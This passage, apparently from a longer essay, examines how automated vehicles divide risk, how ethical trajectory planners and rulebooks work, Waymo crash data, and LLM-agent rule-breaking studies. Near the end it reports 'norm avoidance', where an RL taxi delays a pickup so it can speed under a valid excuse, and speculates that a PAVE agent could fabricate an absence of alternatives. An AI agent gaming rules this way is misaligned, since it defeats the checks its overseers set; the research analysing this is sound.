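Germany has gone further than most countries in putting answers into law. In 2017 a government ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers and others published rules for automated driving. The rules prohibit distinguishing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and prohibit offsetting victims against one another. They also say that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's members could not agree on how to reconcile these last two statements, but they agreed that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. Mayer and colleagues interpret the rules to mean that a car may never kill a pedestrian to save its passengers, however many there are. Most of their participants disagreed when there were several passengers, even when they imagined being the pedestrian.

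Parliament adopted only part of this. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move driverless vehicles from testing to regular operation and became law in July 2021. The law requires an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm, puts human life first, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It neither forbids nor requires a car to sacrifice one person to save several.

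The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree issued the following year, dealt with passengers. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, the 2022 text does not let it prioritize its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative reportedly promised that the company's cars would put their occupants first, though the company said that the press had misrepresented him. Parliament amended the decree in May 2026. Under the 2022 wording, the rule seems to exclude every position of the knob above 0.5, so an owner could set the car to favor other people but not its occupants.

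### The settings owners already have

Some owners already choose how their cars treat strangers on every trip. Tesla lets drivers pick a driving style for its Full Self-Driving software, which they have to supervise. Early versions offered Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla warned that an Assertive car would follow other cars more closely and might roll slowly through stop signs without stopping.

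Tesla offered a function that let its cars roll through all-way stops without fully stopping. It worked only on slow streets, below 5.6 miles per hour, and when the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but the function saved the owner seconds by putting at risk anyone the cameras had missed. In February 2022, after discussions with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the function with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

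Tesla kept the styles themselves, and in October 2025 it released a faster one called Mad Max. NHTSA said that it was seeking information from the company and that the person behind the wheel remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. The same month, the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

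NHTSA's statement puts responsibility on the person who picks the style, much as the knob would. In the rolling-stop recall, however, Tesla had to act even though owners had chosen the setting. Contissa and colleagues would agree with that, because they hold a manufacturer liable if its knob permits an illegal choice. A legal but pushy style is harder to deal with. If a car passes a cyclist with a little less room than it could have left, its owner arrives slightly earlier and the cyclist runs slightly more risk, and usually no crash draws attention to the trade-off.

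## Dividing risk fairly in ordinary driving

When a car squeezes past a cyclist, the cyclist runs slightly more risk so that the people in the car can arrive slightly sooner. A single pass usually harms nobody, but a fleet that passes cyclists this way all day will eventually hit one. On every trip, a car has to decide how much room to leave, how early to brake and when to pull out, while few cars will ever have to choose between victims. In *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have concentrated on the rare dilemmas, although similar conflicts arise in routine driving whenever legality, efficiency and comfort favour different actions.

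Car companies have considered such choices. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent for adjusting a car's position within its lane. The car could move away from a truck even if this brought it closer to a small car. It could also leave more room for *vulnerable road users*, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle around them. A car using either approach might drive for years without a crash, but the two approaches would put different people at risk.

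### Probability times severity

The *risk* a maneuver imposes on a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm she would suffer in it. Two people in the same collision can therefore face very different risks.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate severity from the sudden change in speed that each party undergoes. If $v$ is the speed at which A and B run into each other, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their masses, the change for A is

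$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v$$

Suppose a 1,500 kg car traveling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. She is traveling at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. They collide at a relative speed of 30 km/h, which changes her speed by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A second formula, which the researchers fitted to US crash records, converts the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the chance of a serious injury. The researchers treated people inside and outside vehicles separately, and deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

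Now suppose the car is about to overtake the cyclist while another car is coming the other way. In this invented example, a collision with the cyclist has a harm score of 0.5 for her and 0 for the car's passenger. A collision with the oncoming car has a score of 0.1 for the people in both cars. All figures in the table are per million passes.

| Path | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with oncoming car | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Total risk |
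|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 20 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.2 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A planner that considers only its passenger passes close. A planner that minimizes the number of collisions also passes close, because doing so causes 21 collisions, while passing wide causes 24. A planner that minimizes total risk passes wide, which exposes its passenger to twenty times as much risk as passing close, though the risk is still very small.

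### Five principles in one planner

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built a planner that tries to divide risk fairly. It estimates the risk to every road user on each candidate path, then sets aside any path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*, unless no other path is available. With a limit of 5 on any one person's risk, for example, the close pass would be out. The planner scores the remaining paths for comfort, progress and risk, and follows the best. The risk part of the score is

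$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk across all road users, which is 3.4 for the close pass and 2 for the wide one. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, which is 6.6 for the close pass and 0 for the wide one. $J_M$ follows the maximin idea and depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It doesn't help choose between the two passes here, since the car could hit the cyclist on either path.

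$J_R$ reduces the weight of a person's risk if she is responsible for it, for example because she broke a traffic rule or was the driver behind in a rear-end collision. People in motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because of the mass they bring onto the road. The discount never reaches 100%, so everyone's safety always counts for something. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the discount will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of a car just because they know it will stop. They concede that the software may be unable to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. A child who chases a ball into the road raises the same difficulty.

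They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. All three drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Based on the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users, the ethical planner left the car with about as much risk as the selfish one but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly less. Vulnerable road users still carried more risk than anyone else, because a collision would hurt them more.

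These are the planner's own estimates. When Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm from the crashes in the simulation, third parties fared about equally under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated traffic could not react to the car.

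Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticize the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their criticism: the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and the principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Such conflicts are easy to construct. If one path gives two people risks of 2 and 4 and another gives each a risk of 5, the equality term favors the second path, even though it is worse for both. The maximin term favors a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 0.5 over a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9, a choice almost nobody would make.

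A defender can answer that anyone with more than one value faces conflicts, which the weights exist to settle. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to society and used equal weights in their test, but equal weights do not give the terms equal influence. In the overtaking example, the average risk is a few millionths while the maximin term is 0.5. The researchers shrink the maximin term by raising it to a power, so the choice of that power matters at least as much as the weights.

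Averaging also gives each person less weight as the number of people grows, just as it did on the sidewalk. A cyclist whose risk is 10 adds 5 to the average if she and the car are alone on the road, but only 1 if eight other cars are nearby and in no danger.

### Egoistic, altruistic and collective risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. Suppose a robotaxi overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The robotaxi's sensors have tracked the other car throughout, so the maneuver looks safe. The other driver did not know the robotaxi was there and may brake or swerve. Her risk is higher because she knows less, even if both cars are equally sturdy.

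Their planner therefore makes two estimates for each road user $o$ at each moment $n$ of the next few seconds. $R_n^{\text{car}\leftarrow o}$ is the risk that the other road user poses to the car. $R_n^{o\leftarrow\text{car}}$ is the risk that the car poses to the other road user, given how well that person can predict what the car will do. These estimates go into three alternative costs:

$$J_{\text{ego}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_n\sum_o \delta_n R_n^{\text{car}\leftarrow o} \qquad J_{\text{alt}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_n\sum_o \delta_n R_n^{o\leftarrow\text{car}} \qquad J_{\text{coll}} = \frac{J_{\text{ego}} + J_{\text{alt}}}{2}$$

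$N$ is the number of other road users, $\delta_n$ depends on how far ahead the risk lies, and $w$ weights risk against keeping to the intended route and speed. The three costs apply SVO angles of 0°, 90° and 45° to risk.

The researchers used 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at merges, and 65 from recordings of US Highway 101. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times each with the altruistic and collective costs, assuming in turn that other road users were good, middling or poor at predicting the car. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars let it pass. In one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if it assumed that other road users could predict it well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind them.

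Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by between 7.45% and 8.71% and lowered the risk cost per other road user by between 8.4% and 22.28%. These are percentages of different amounts, so they do not show whether the total risk cost fell. Tolksdorf and colleagues report the total separately, and it was the same or lower with the collective planner at every level of uncertainty. The car also lost little time with the collective planner, as the average distance it covered stayed within 2% of the egoistic car's in all three types of scenario.

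The altruistic planner had the worst total. Like any agent at 90°, it accepts a large loss to itself for a tiny gain to someone else. In the simulations it put the car at significantly more risk, without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. At merges where the others could predict the car well, it drove closer to them than the egoistic planner did, with its center an average of 7.81 meters from the nearest vehicle's, compared with 9.31 meters. This is probably because the others' estimated risk stayed low at close range, while the altruistic planner ignored the car's own uncertainty about the others.

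This kind of altruism leaves out the risk to passengers, who have as strong a claim to safety as anyone else. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to be hurt, so something close to the altruistic cost might suit it well, though the researchers did not test this.

The planner was built to minimize collective risk, so its good score on that measure is unsurprising. How little the car gave up is more informative, but that result has several limits. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, whereas real drivers would often have slowed down or moved over. The researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand, because hardly any models yet exist of how well others can predict a car, and they gave everyone in a scene the same level. T-junctions made up 80% of the scenarios and so dominate the averages. The researchers report no separate results for cyclists or pedestrians. Their model of severity understates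 some of the asymmetry between the two sides, so they expect a better model to show larger differences.

### How people want risk shared

Tolksdorf and colleagues compare their collective car to human drivers, who they say put themselves at risk for others. For this claim, they cite Krügel and Uhl's survey, which asked people how an automated car should drive and did not observe anyone driving.

In a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany, each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Participants kept the car near the middle when there was one person on each side. When the numbers differed, they moved it toward the vehicle with fewer people, accepting a higher chance of a crash to put fewer lives at stake.

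They did much the same when they imagined riding in the car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. The shift was modest. In the fitted trend, going from one person on each side to five against one moved the car roughly nine steps for observers and six for passengers, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was the safest place for them, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why passengers left it.

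Krügel and Uhl asked only where such a car should drive, so these answers don't show whether people would buy one. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) found that most participants would program a car that could not save both to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, but that their choices depended on the risk of injury they perceived.

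Participants gave cyclists only slightly more room than a car with one occupant, and the difference could be due to chance. But the survey made every collision equally deadly, so participants had no reason to account for cyclists being more fragile. On a real road, people might leave cyclists more room for that reason.

The pattern also appears outside Germany. For *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimize the probability of an accident.

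### A smaller total and a fair division

A city can reduce the total harm on its roads without dividing the remaining harm fairly. The table gives invented yearly injury counts before robotaxis arrive and under three possible fleets.

| | People in cars | Cyclists and pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fleet B | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Fleet C | 10 | 26 | 36 |

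Fleets A and B have the same total, but all of A's benefit goes to people in cars, while B reduces injuries in both groups by 60%. C has the lowest total and leaves cyclists and pedestrians worse off than before.

An equal percentage reduction in risk is only one idea of fairness. Someone could argue that cyclists deserve a larger reduction, because they start with more risk per mile and create little of it. Equal levels of risk would be much harder to achieve, since a planner can't give cyclists the physical protection of a car. A car could get closer by slowing down near bicycles and not overtaking them, but at some point most people would probably find the delay excessive. The case against A is simpler, because people outside the cars got no reduction in risk, although another fleet with the same total could have given them a large share.

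### What the crash data show

Waymo's crash record gives some indication of which of these fleets it resembles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund. At the time, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, whereas people often leave small crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and kept only those crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

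That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. In the table below, the expected number is how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Ratio of rates | 95% confidence interval |
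|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| A pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| A cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| A motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The overall reduction is well established. The figure for cyclists looks like Fleet A, but it rests on three crashes, and one fewer would have lowered the ratio to about 0.8. The interval extends from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate. The good figure for pedestrians is just as fragile. Over 500 million miles, we would expect about 25 crashes with cyclists at the human rate and about 8 with a 68% reduction, a difference that would be fairly easy to detect.

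The comparison may also be unfair to Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Those streets probably have more cyclists per mile. Companies also had to report very minor contact with vulnerable road users that might never have been reported to the police.

Fault also shows how risk is divided. Across all companies, including cars with test drivers on board, the automated vehicle was the likely or possible main contributor in 14% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, and in 3 of the 5 that involved cyclists. The cyclist sample is again tiny, but it doesn't support the idea that the cyclists were usually to blame.

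Waymo's rate of crashes causing injury was 81% lower than that of human drivers, partly because 31 of its 64 cars had nobody inside. Leaving a car empty prevents injuries to occupants but doesn't protect cyclists, so this part of the improvement comes entirely from fewer injuries to people in vehicles.

In 2024, Waymo's own researchers reported a 55% lower crash rate over 7.1 million miles. Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo but relied partly on company data. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the companies wrote the incident descriptions, nearly all of which had some details removed. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them. The data also end in 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board has since begun investigating a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

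Even a reliable figure for pedestrians could hide an uneven division of risk among them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It hit nobody in 50 test cases with a person at a crosswalk, but it hit the person in 79% of 33 cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. The gap shows how much a single average could hide, but the rates can't be applied to Waymo's cars, because Autoware performs far worse than commercial robotaxis appear to.

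### Does a large reduction excuse an uneven one?

A supporter of robotaxis could concede that the division is uneven but think it matters little. In the invented city, Fleet A prevents injuries to 60 people every year. If the city kept it out because cyclists gained nothing, those 60 people would be hurt and no cyclist would be safer. Insisting on equal shares can leave some people worse off and nobody better off, as the equality term in the Munich formula does when it rates two risks of 5 as better than risks of 2 and 4.

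This is a strong argument for letting Fleet A onto the roads but a weak one for leaving its planner unchanged, because it compares A only with human drivers and leaves out B. Once the cars are running, the operator can move from A toward B by changing how the planner weighs other people's risk. The total reduction cannot justify staying with A, because B achieves the same total. The supporter would need to show that the change has serious drawbacks. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, it raised the car's risk by less than 9%, though nobody has shown that the tradeoff would be as favorable on real streets.

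Fleet C is harder to justify because its low total depends on extra injuries to people outside the cars. Residents who drive and cycle equally often might still accept it, but those who only walk or cycle would face more risk and get none of the safety benefit. The German ethics commission's principle that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't would count against C regardless of its total.

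Lower crash rates are also weaker evidence for the supporter's case than they seem. Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. An attentive driver might leave a cyclist more room than the average driver does. The rates are also per mile, while the risk to cyclists depends on the total miles that cars drive around them. If robotaxis added a fifth to a city's traffic and hit cyclists as often per mile as human drivers do, cyclists would have 20% more crashes, even if the robotaxis' overall crash rate per mile were two-thirds lower than that of human drivers.

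## Rules as limits and rules as costs

A car's planner can treat a rule against passing cyclists too closely as a cost or as a limit. If the rule is a cost, the car will pass closely whenever that saves enough time, but if it is a limit, the car won't do so however much time it would save. Designers face the same choice with a traffic law or a promise to make room for wheelchairs, and neither form works well by itself.

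### What an injury costs and what caution costs

Suppose a robotaxi can save three seconds at a certain crosswalk by approaching it faster, which adds one chance in ten million of injuring someone. The operator's cost function counts an injury as 20 million seconds of delay. The extra risk therefore counts as two seconds of delay, so the planner chooses the faster approach. If the fleet does this ten million times, it injures about one more person and saves its passengers 30 million seconds, almost a year, though hardly any of them will have noticed their three seconds.

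The operator could count an injury as 40 million seconds instead. The car would then slow down at this crosswalk, but it would still speed up wherever the same risk saved it more than four seconds.

Under *strict priority*, the planner compares routes by injury risk first, and by travel time only if the risks are equal. Suppose one route takes ten minutes with an injury risk of 1.1 in a billion, and another takes three hours with a risk of 1.0 in a billion. The car would take the three-hour route. Calculated risks are almost never exactly equal, so travel time would hardly ever affect the choice.

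Designers can repair this by treating all risks below a threshold as equal. With a threshold of one in 100 million, both routes are acceptable and the car takes the shorter one. The maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner is a limit of this kind. But a limit on each decision does not cap the total risk from many decisions. A fleet that makes ten million maneuvers a day, each just under the threshold, will injure someone about every ten days. Somebody has to monitor the total, because the planner in a single car can't measure it.

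### Rulebooks

A planner with many rules needs a way to settle conflicts among them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method its authors used for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. The paper defines a *rule* as a formula that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit multiplied by its excess speed. For collisions with people, it could be the energy the impact transfers to their bodies. The scores matter most when the car has to break some rule, because it can use them to identify the smallest violation.

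A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule the first violates more, it violates some higher-ranking rule less. Designers may leave some pairs unranked. They may also give several rules equal rank and combine their scores with weights, so a rulebook can contain both strict priorities and tradeoffs.

If a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double solid line, a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above obeying lane markings has it cross the line. Censi and colleagues also had a car pass a stationary vehicle under two rankings of the same rules. When the rule about leaving enough clearance ranked above the rule about staying in lane, the car crossed the lane boundary. When they swapped the two, it stayed in its lane and passed with less clearance. If a regulator left the two rules unranked, each manufacturer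 could choose the order.

In their most troubling example, which involves fault, the researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 meters ahead of a test car, one in each lane, both moving slowly toward it. The car was traveling at 9.5 meters per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, the planner kept the car in its lane, where the impact would be harder but would not be its fault, because the oncoming vehicle was on the wrong side of the road.

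That order suits an operator that fears lawsuits, but it can increase harm. Under strict priority, a slight bump that is the car's fault counts as worse than a severe crash that isn't. The Munich planner's discount for responsibility is milder because it never reaches 100%.

nuTonomy's own rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals," in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of everything else open to discussion. They wanted national or global regulations to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate, and did not think engineers should choose them.

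### Pedestrians 25 meters ahead

The original rulebooks rank outcomes, but a planner has to choose before it knows the outcome. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, therefore gives each rule $r$ a risk measure $\rho$, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold $\gamma$. The score of a path $\tau$ under the rule becomes

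$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

so that any risk below the threshold counts as zero. This prevents the top rule from deciding everything by itself.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is traveling at 15 meters per second toward a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk, 25 meters ahead. One of them might trip or step into the road. Some would cross if the car slowed down, thinking it was letting them go. Avoiding a collision ranks first and keeping to the lane second. Helping the flow of traffic and keeping the passenger comfortable rank below both, with no ranking between them. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

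| Maneuver | Chance that someone enters the road | Collision score if so | Average collision score | Other rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

If the designer uses the average collision score and tolerates no risk, only braking to a stop and moving over remain, and the car stops because that keeps it closer to its lane. If the designer tolerates a meter's deviation from the lane, the car moves over. If the designer ignores collisions with a probability of up to 0.1%, the car keeps going. If the designer uses the worst case with a threshold of 200, the car slows gently, which has the highest average collision score of the four options. The worst-case measure leaves out the fact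 that slowing down makes someone ten times more likely to enter the road, so it is less cautious here than it sounds.

The example is deliberately simple. Braking at the assumed rate takes exactly 25 meters, so any delay before the brakes engage would carry the car into the pedestrians' path. The example also leaves out traffic behind the car and in the other lane. Wongpiromsarn mentions a real case in Romania where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid someone who had fallen into the road.

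Wongpiromsarn concludes that no maneuver is best under every risk measure, but argues that the method at least lets people trace the reason for each choice. That would help a regulator, provided the operator discloses the risk measures and thresholds as well as the order of the rules. Two companies with identical rulebooks could use different measures or thresholds, so one company's cars might stop where the other's drove on.

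### A promise never to cause a crash

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into limits that a car can check as it drives. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They doubted that test driving could ever prove a car safe enough. By their estimate, human drivers cause about one death per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

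RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a crash, because a car with others on all sides can't stop them from hitting it. It promises that the car will never *cause* one and will allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. To keep that promise, the car maintains minimum distances. A simplified formula for the gap to the car in front is

$$d = v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

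where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $t$ is the rear car's response time, $b$ is how hard it will brake, and $B$ is the hardest the front car might brake. (The full version also assumes that the rear car may speed up during its response time.) A shorter gap counts as a dangerous situation, and the car has to respond, usually by braking. Other duties cover cutting in, giving way and driving past places where someone may be hidden from view.

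The formula leaves important choices to the designer. Suppose both cars are traveling at 15 meters per second, the response time is half a second, and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The rear car needs a gap of 21.6 meters if it will brake at 4 m/s², but only 12.2 meters if it will brake at 6 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted companies to settle such values with regulators. The values determine where assertive driving becomes aggressive, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this line depends on what a particular society accepts.

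The mathematical guarantees also have limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to prove that cars following RSS do not collide, but only for movement along the road, not sideways. As *Vision Zero* (2019) acknowledges, the stronger guarantee of no accidents at all holds only if everyone complies, and not all pedestrians and human drivers will. RSS also concerns crashes, so a car could keep every required distance and still never let anyone merge.

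Censi and colleagues say their fault-based rulebook fully captures RSS. If so, RSS shares the rulebook's weakness of requiring a car to avoid blame even when accepting some would reduce the harm.

### The truck in the lane

A delivery truck has stopped in a robotaxi's lane, and the car can get past only by crossing a solid line. If getting past obstacles ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses at once, even if the truck driver is already climbing back into the cab. If lane keeping ranks higher, the car waits until the truck leaves, perhaps for an hour, with traffic lined up behind it. A sensible driver would look at the situation before deciding.

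In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) describe agents that check three conditions before breaking a rule: obeying it would cause real harm (*necessity*), the violation is as small as possible (*proportionality*), and no permitted action would achieve the same result (*absence of alternatives*). A language model uses these conditions to give the violation a legitimacy score from 1 to 100. If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must obey the rule, however much it would gain by breaking it.

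If the truck is about to leave, the car has an alternative to crossing the line and should wait. If the driver is unloading a houseful of furniture and there is no detour, the car could cross slowly when the road is clear, going no farther over the line than it needs to. It is harder to decide whether crossing is necessary. In the researchers' simulation, being 15 minutes late for an important meeting did not justify breaking a rule. By that standard, a robotaxi should stay behind the truck unless, for instance, an ambulance is stuck behind them. Some traffic codes avoid the problem by letting drivers cross the line to get around an obstruction.

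The researchers tested their agents in a small simulated town. In one scenario, eight agents had to escape a burning café through an intersection with a red light. In another, traffic officers stood along the escape route. In a third, people who were late watched others jaywalk. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged over five runs. The ordinary agent used the same model without the three questions.

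| | PAVE | PAVE without the threshold | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed a traffic officer | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Jaywalked after seeing others do it | 4% | 39% | 58% |

During the café fire, the PAVE agents broke traffic rules in 81% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents broke fewer rules because their software rated the fire about as important as everyday events, and some of them queued at the red light.

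The threshold matters, since jaywalking rose almost tenfold without it. But it is only loosely "hard", because it is an instruction in a prompt, and the same language model produces the score and makes the decision. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, agents jaywalked at 10% of opportunities and obeyed officers only 71% of the time. Each agent's threshold also came from its personality, so risk-takers could break rules more easily. An operator could use such a setting to make its whole fleet more willing to break rules.

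Yehia and colleagues count obeying the officers as a success even when an agent's own score justified leaving. That is usually sensible, because an officer may know more than the agent, but an officer can also be wrong about a fire. The researchers did not test officers who contradict each other or emergencies whose seriousness is disputed.

### Arguing about exceptions

In PAVE, the agent judges its own excuses for breaking a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) instead builds a separate judge from the arguments of several parties. In the main example, a driverless taxi must follow a rule against stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis need to stop to let customers in and out, but accepts that this doesn't apply when the taxi is off duty. Law enforcement argues that the exception also shouldn't apply on a fast road or when there is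 parking nearby. If the taxi stops beside a nearly empty parking lot, law enforcement's argument defeats the company's, so the rule applies again and the judge records a violation.

During training, the taxi learns separate estimates of its future reward and its future violations. It then picks the actions with the fewest expected violations and, among those, the one with the highest reward. Alcaraz keeps the two apart because a large enough reward could otherwise pay for any violation. One example has three actions:

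| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward | Reward minus 5 per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **10** | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | **15** |
| C | 0.2 | 15 | 14 |

The last column adds an invented penalty of 5 points per violation. With this penalty, the agent chooses B and breaks the rule. Strict priority selects A. Alcaraz also offers a tolerant version, which accepts up to 0.3 more expected violations than the minimum and selects C. In a test on a small grid, a taxi using strict priority stayed off the sidewalk, while one using the tolerant version cut across it for a higher reward.

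Another test exposed a problem for any system that allows exceptions. The taxi was allowed to speed in the evening if its passenger was late. When waiting carried no penalty, it learned to delay collecting its passenger until evening so that it could speed. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. The judge found no violation, because the excuse was valid at the moment of speeding. A PAVE agent might get around its three questions in the same way, by letting its legal options run out and then reporting that it has none. A judge would have to examine how the emergency arose as well as how the agent responded to it.

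The result also depends on whose arguments the system includes. In this example, the only parties are the taxi company and law enforcement. Alcaraz says that designers could add others, such as the customer or the local administration. A cyclist would presumably object to taxis that stop in the road, but her objection counts only if someone adds it to the system.

### Paying to park illegally

Sifakis describes norms as enforceable but not absolute. A concrete barrier stops a car, whereas running a red light only risks a penalty, so an agent may weigh the gain from a violation against the sanction. An operator can make the same calculation about parking tickets for a whole fleet.

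Suppose a robotaxi can pick up a passenger in a bus lane or spend four minutes reaching a legal space, and each minute costs the operator $1. The fine is $100, but the city catches only one illegal stop in 50, so each stop costs $2 in fines on average. The planner saves $2 by stopping in the bus lane, and the rest of the fleet will do the same wherever the numbers are similar. If the software learns from its costs, it may also discover which streets the city rarely tickets, without anyone at the company deciding to exploit this.

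An economist might reply that the city has set the fine too low. If the stop delays 40 bus passengers by 30 seconds each and their time is worth $20 an hour, it costs them $6.67 in total. At the same rate of detection, a fine of about $333 would make the operator bear that cost. The car would then stop in the bus lane only when this saved the operator more than the bus passengers lost. Millard-Ball's charge for cruising cars is based on the same reasoning.

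This works reasonably well for delays but badly when the car blocks a curb ramp that someone in a wheelchair needs, because paying the city does not mean that person has consented. Most people also see a difference between a parking fee, which buys the use of a space, and a fine, which expresses disapproval. A planner that adds both to its costs treats them as the same thing.

A designer can keep rules as limits rather than costs by ranking legality above profit, so that fines never enter the calculation. But a strict ranking could leave a passenger who can barely walk stranded several blocks from the nearest legal space. An explicit exception for her would be better than a budget for tickets, because the budget would also cover passengers who just prefer to be picked up at the door.

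### Agents that refuse illegal orders

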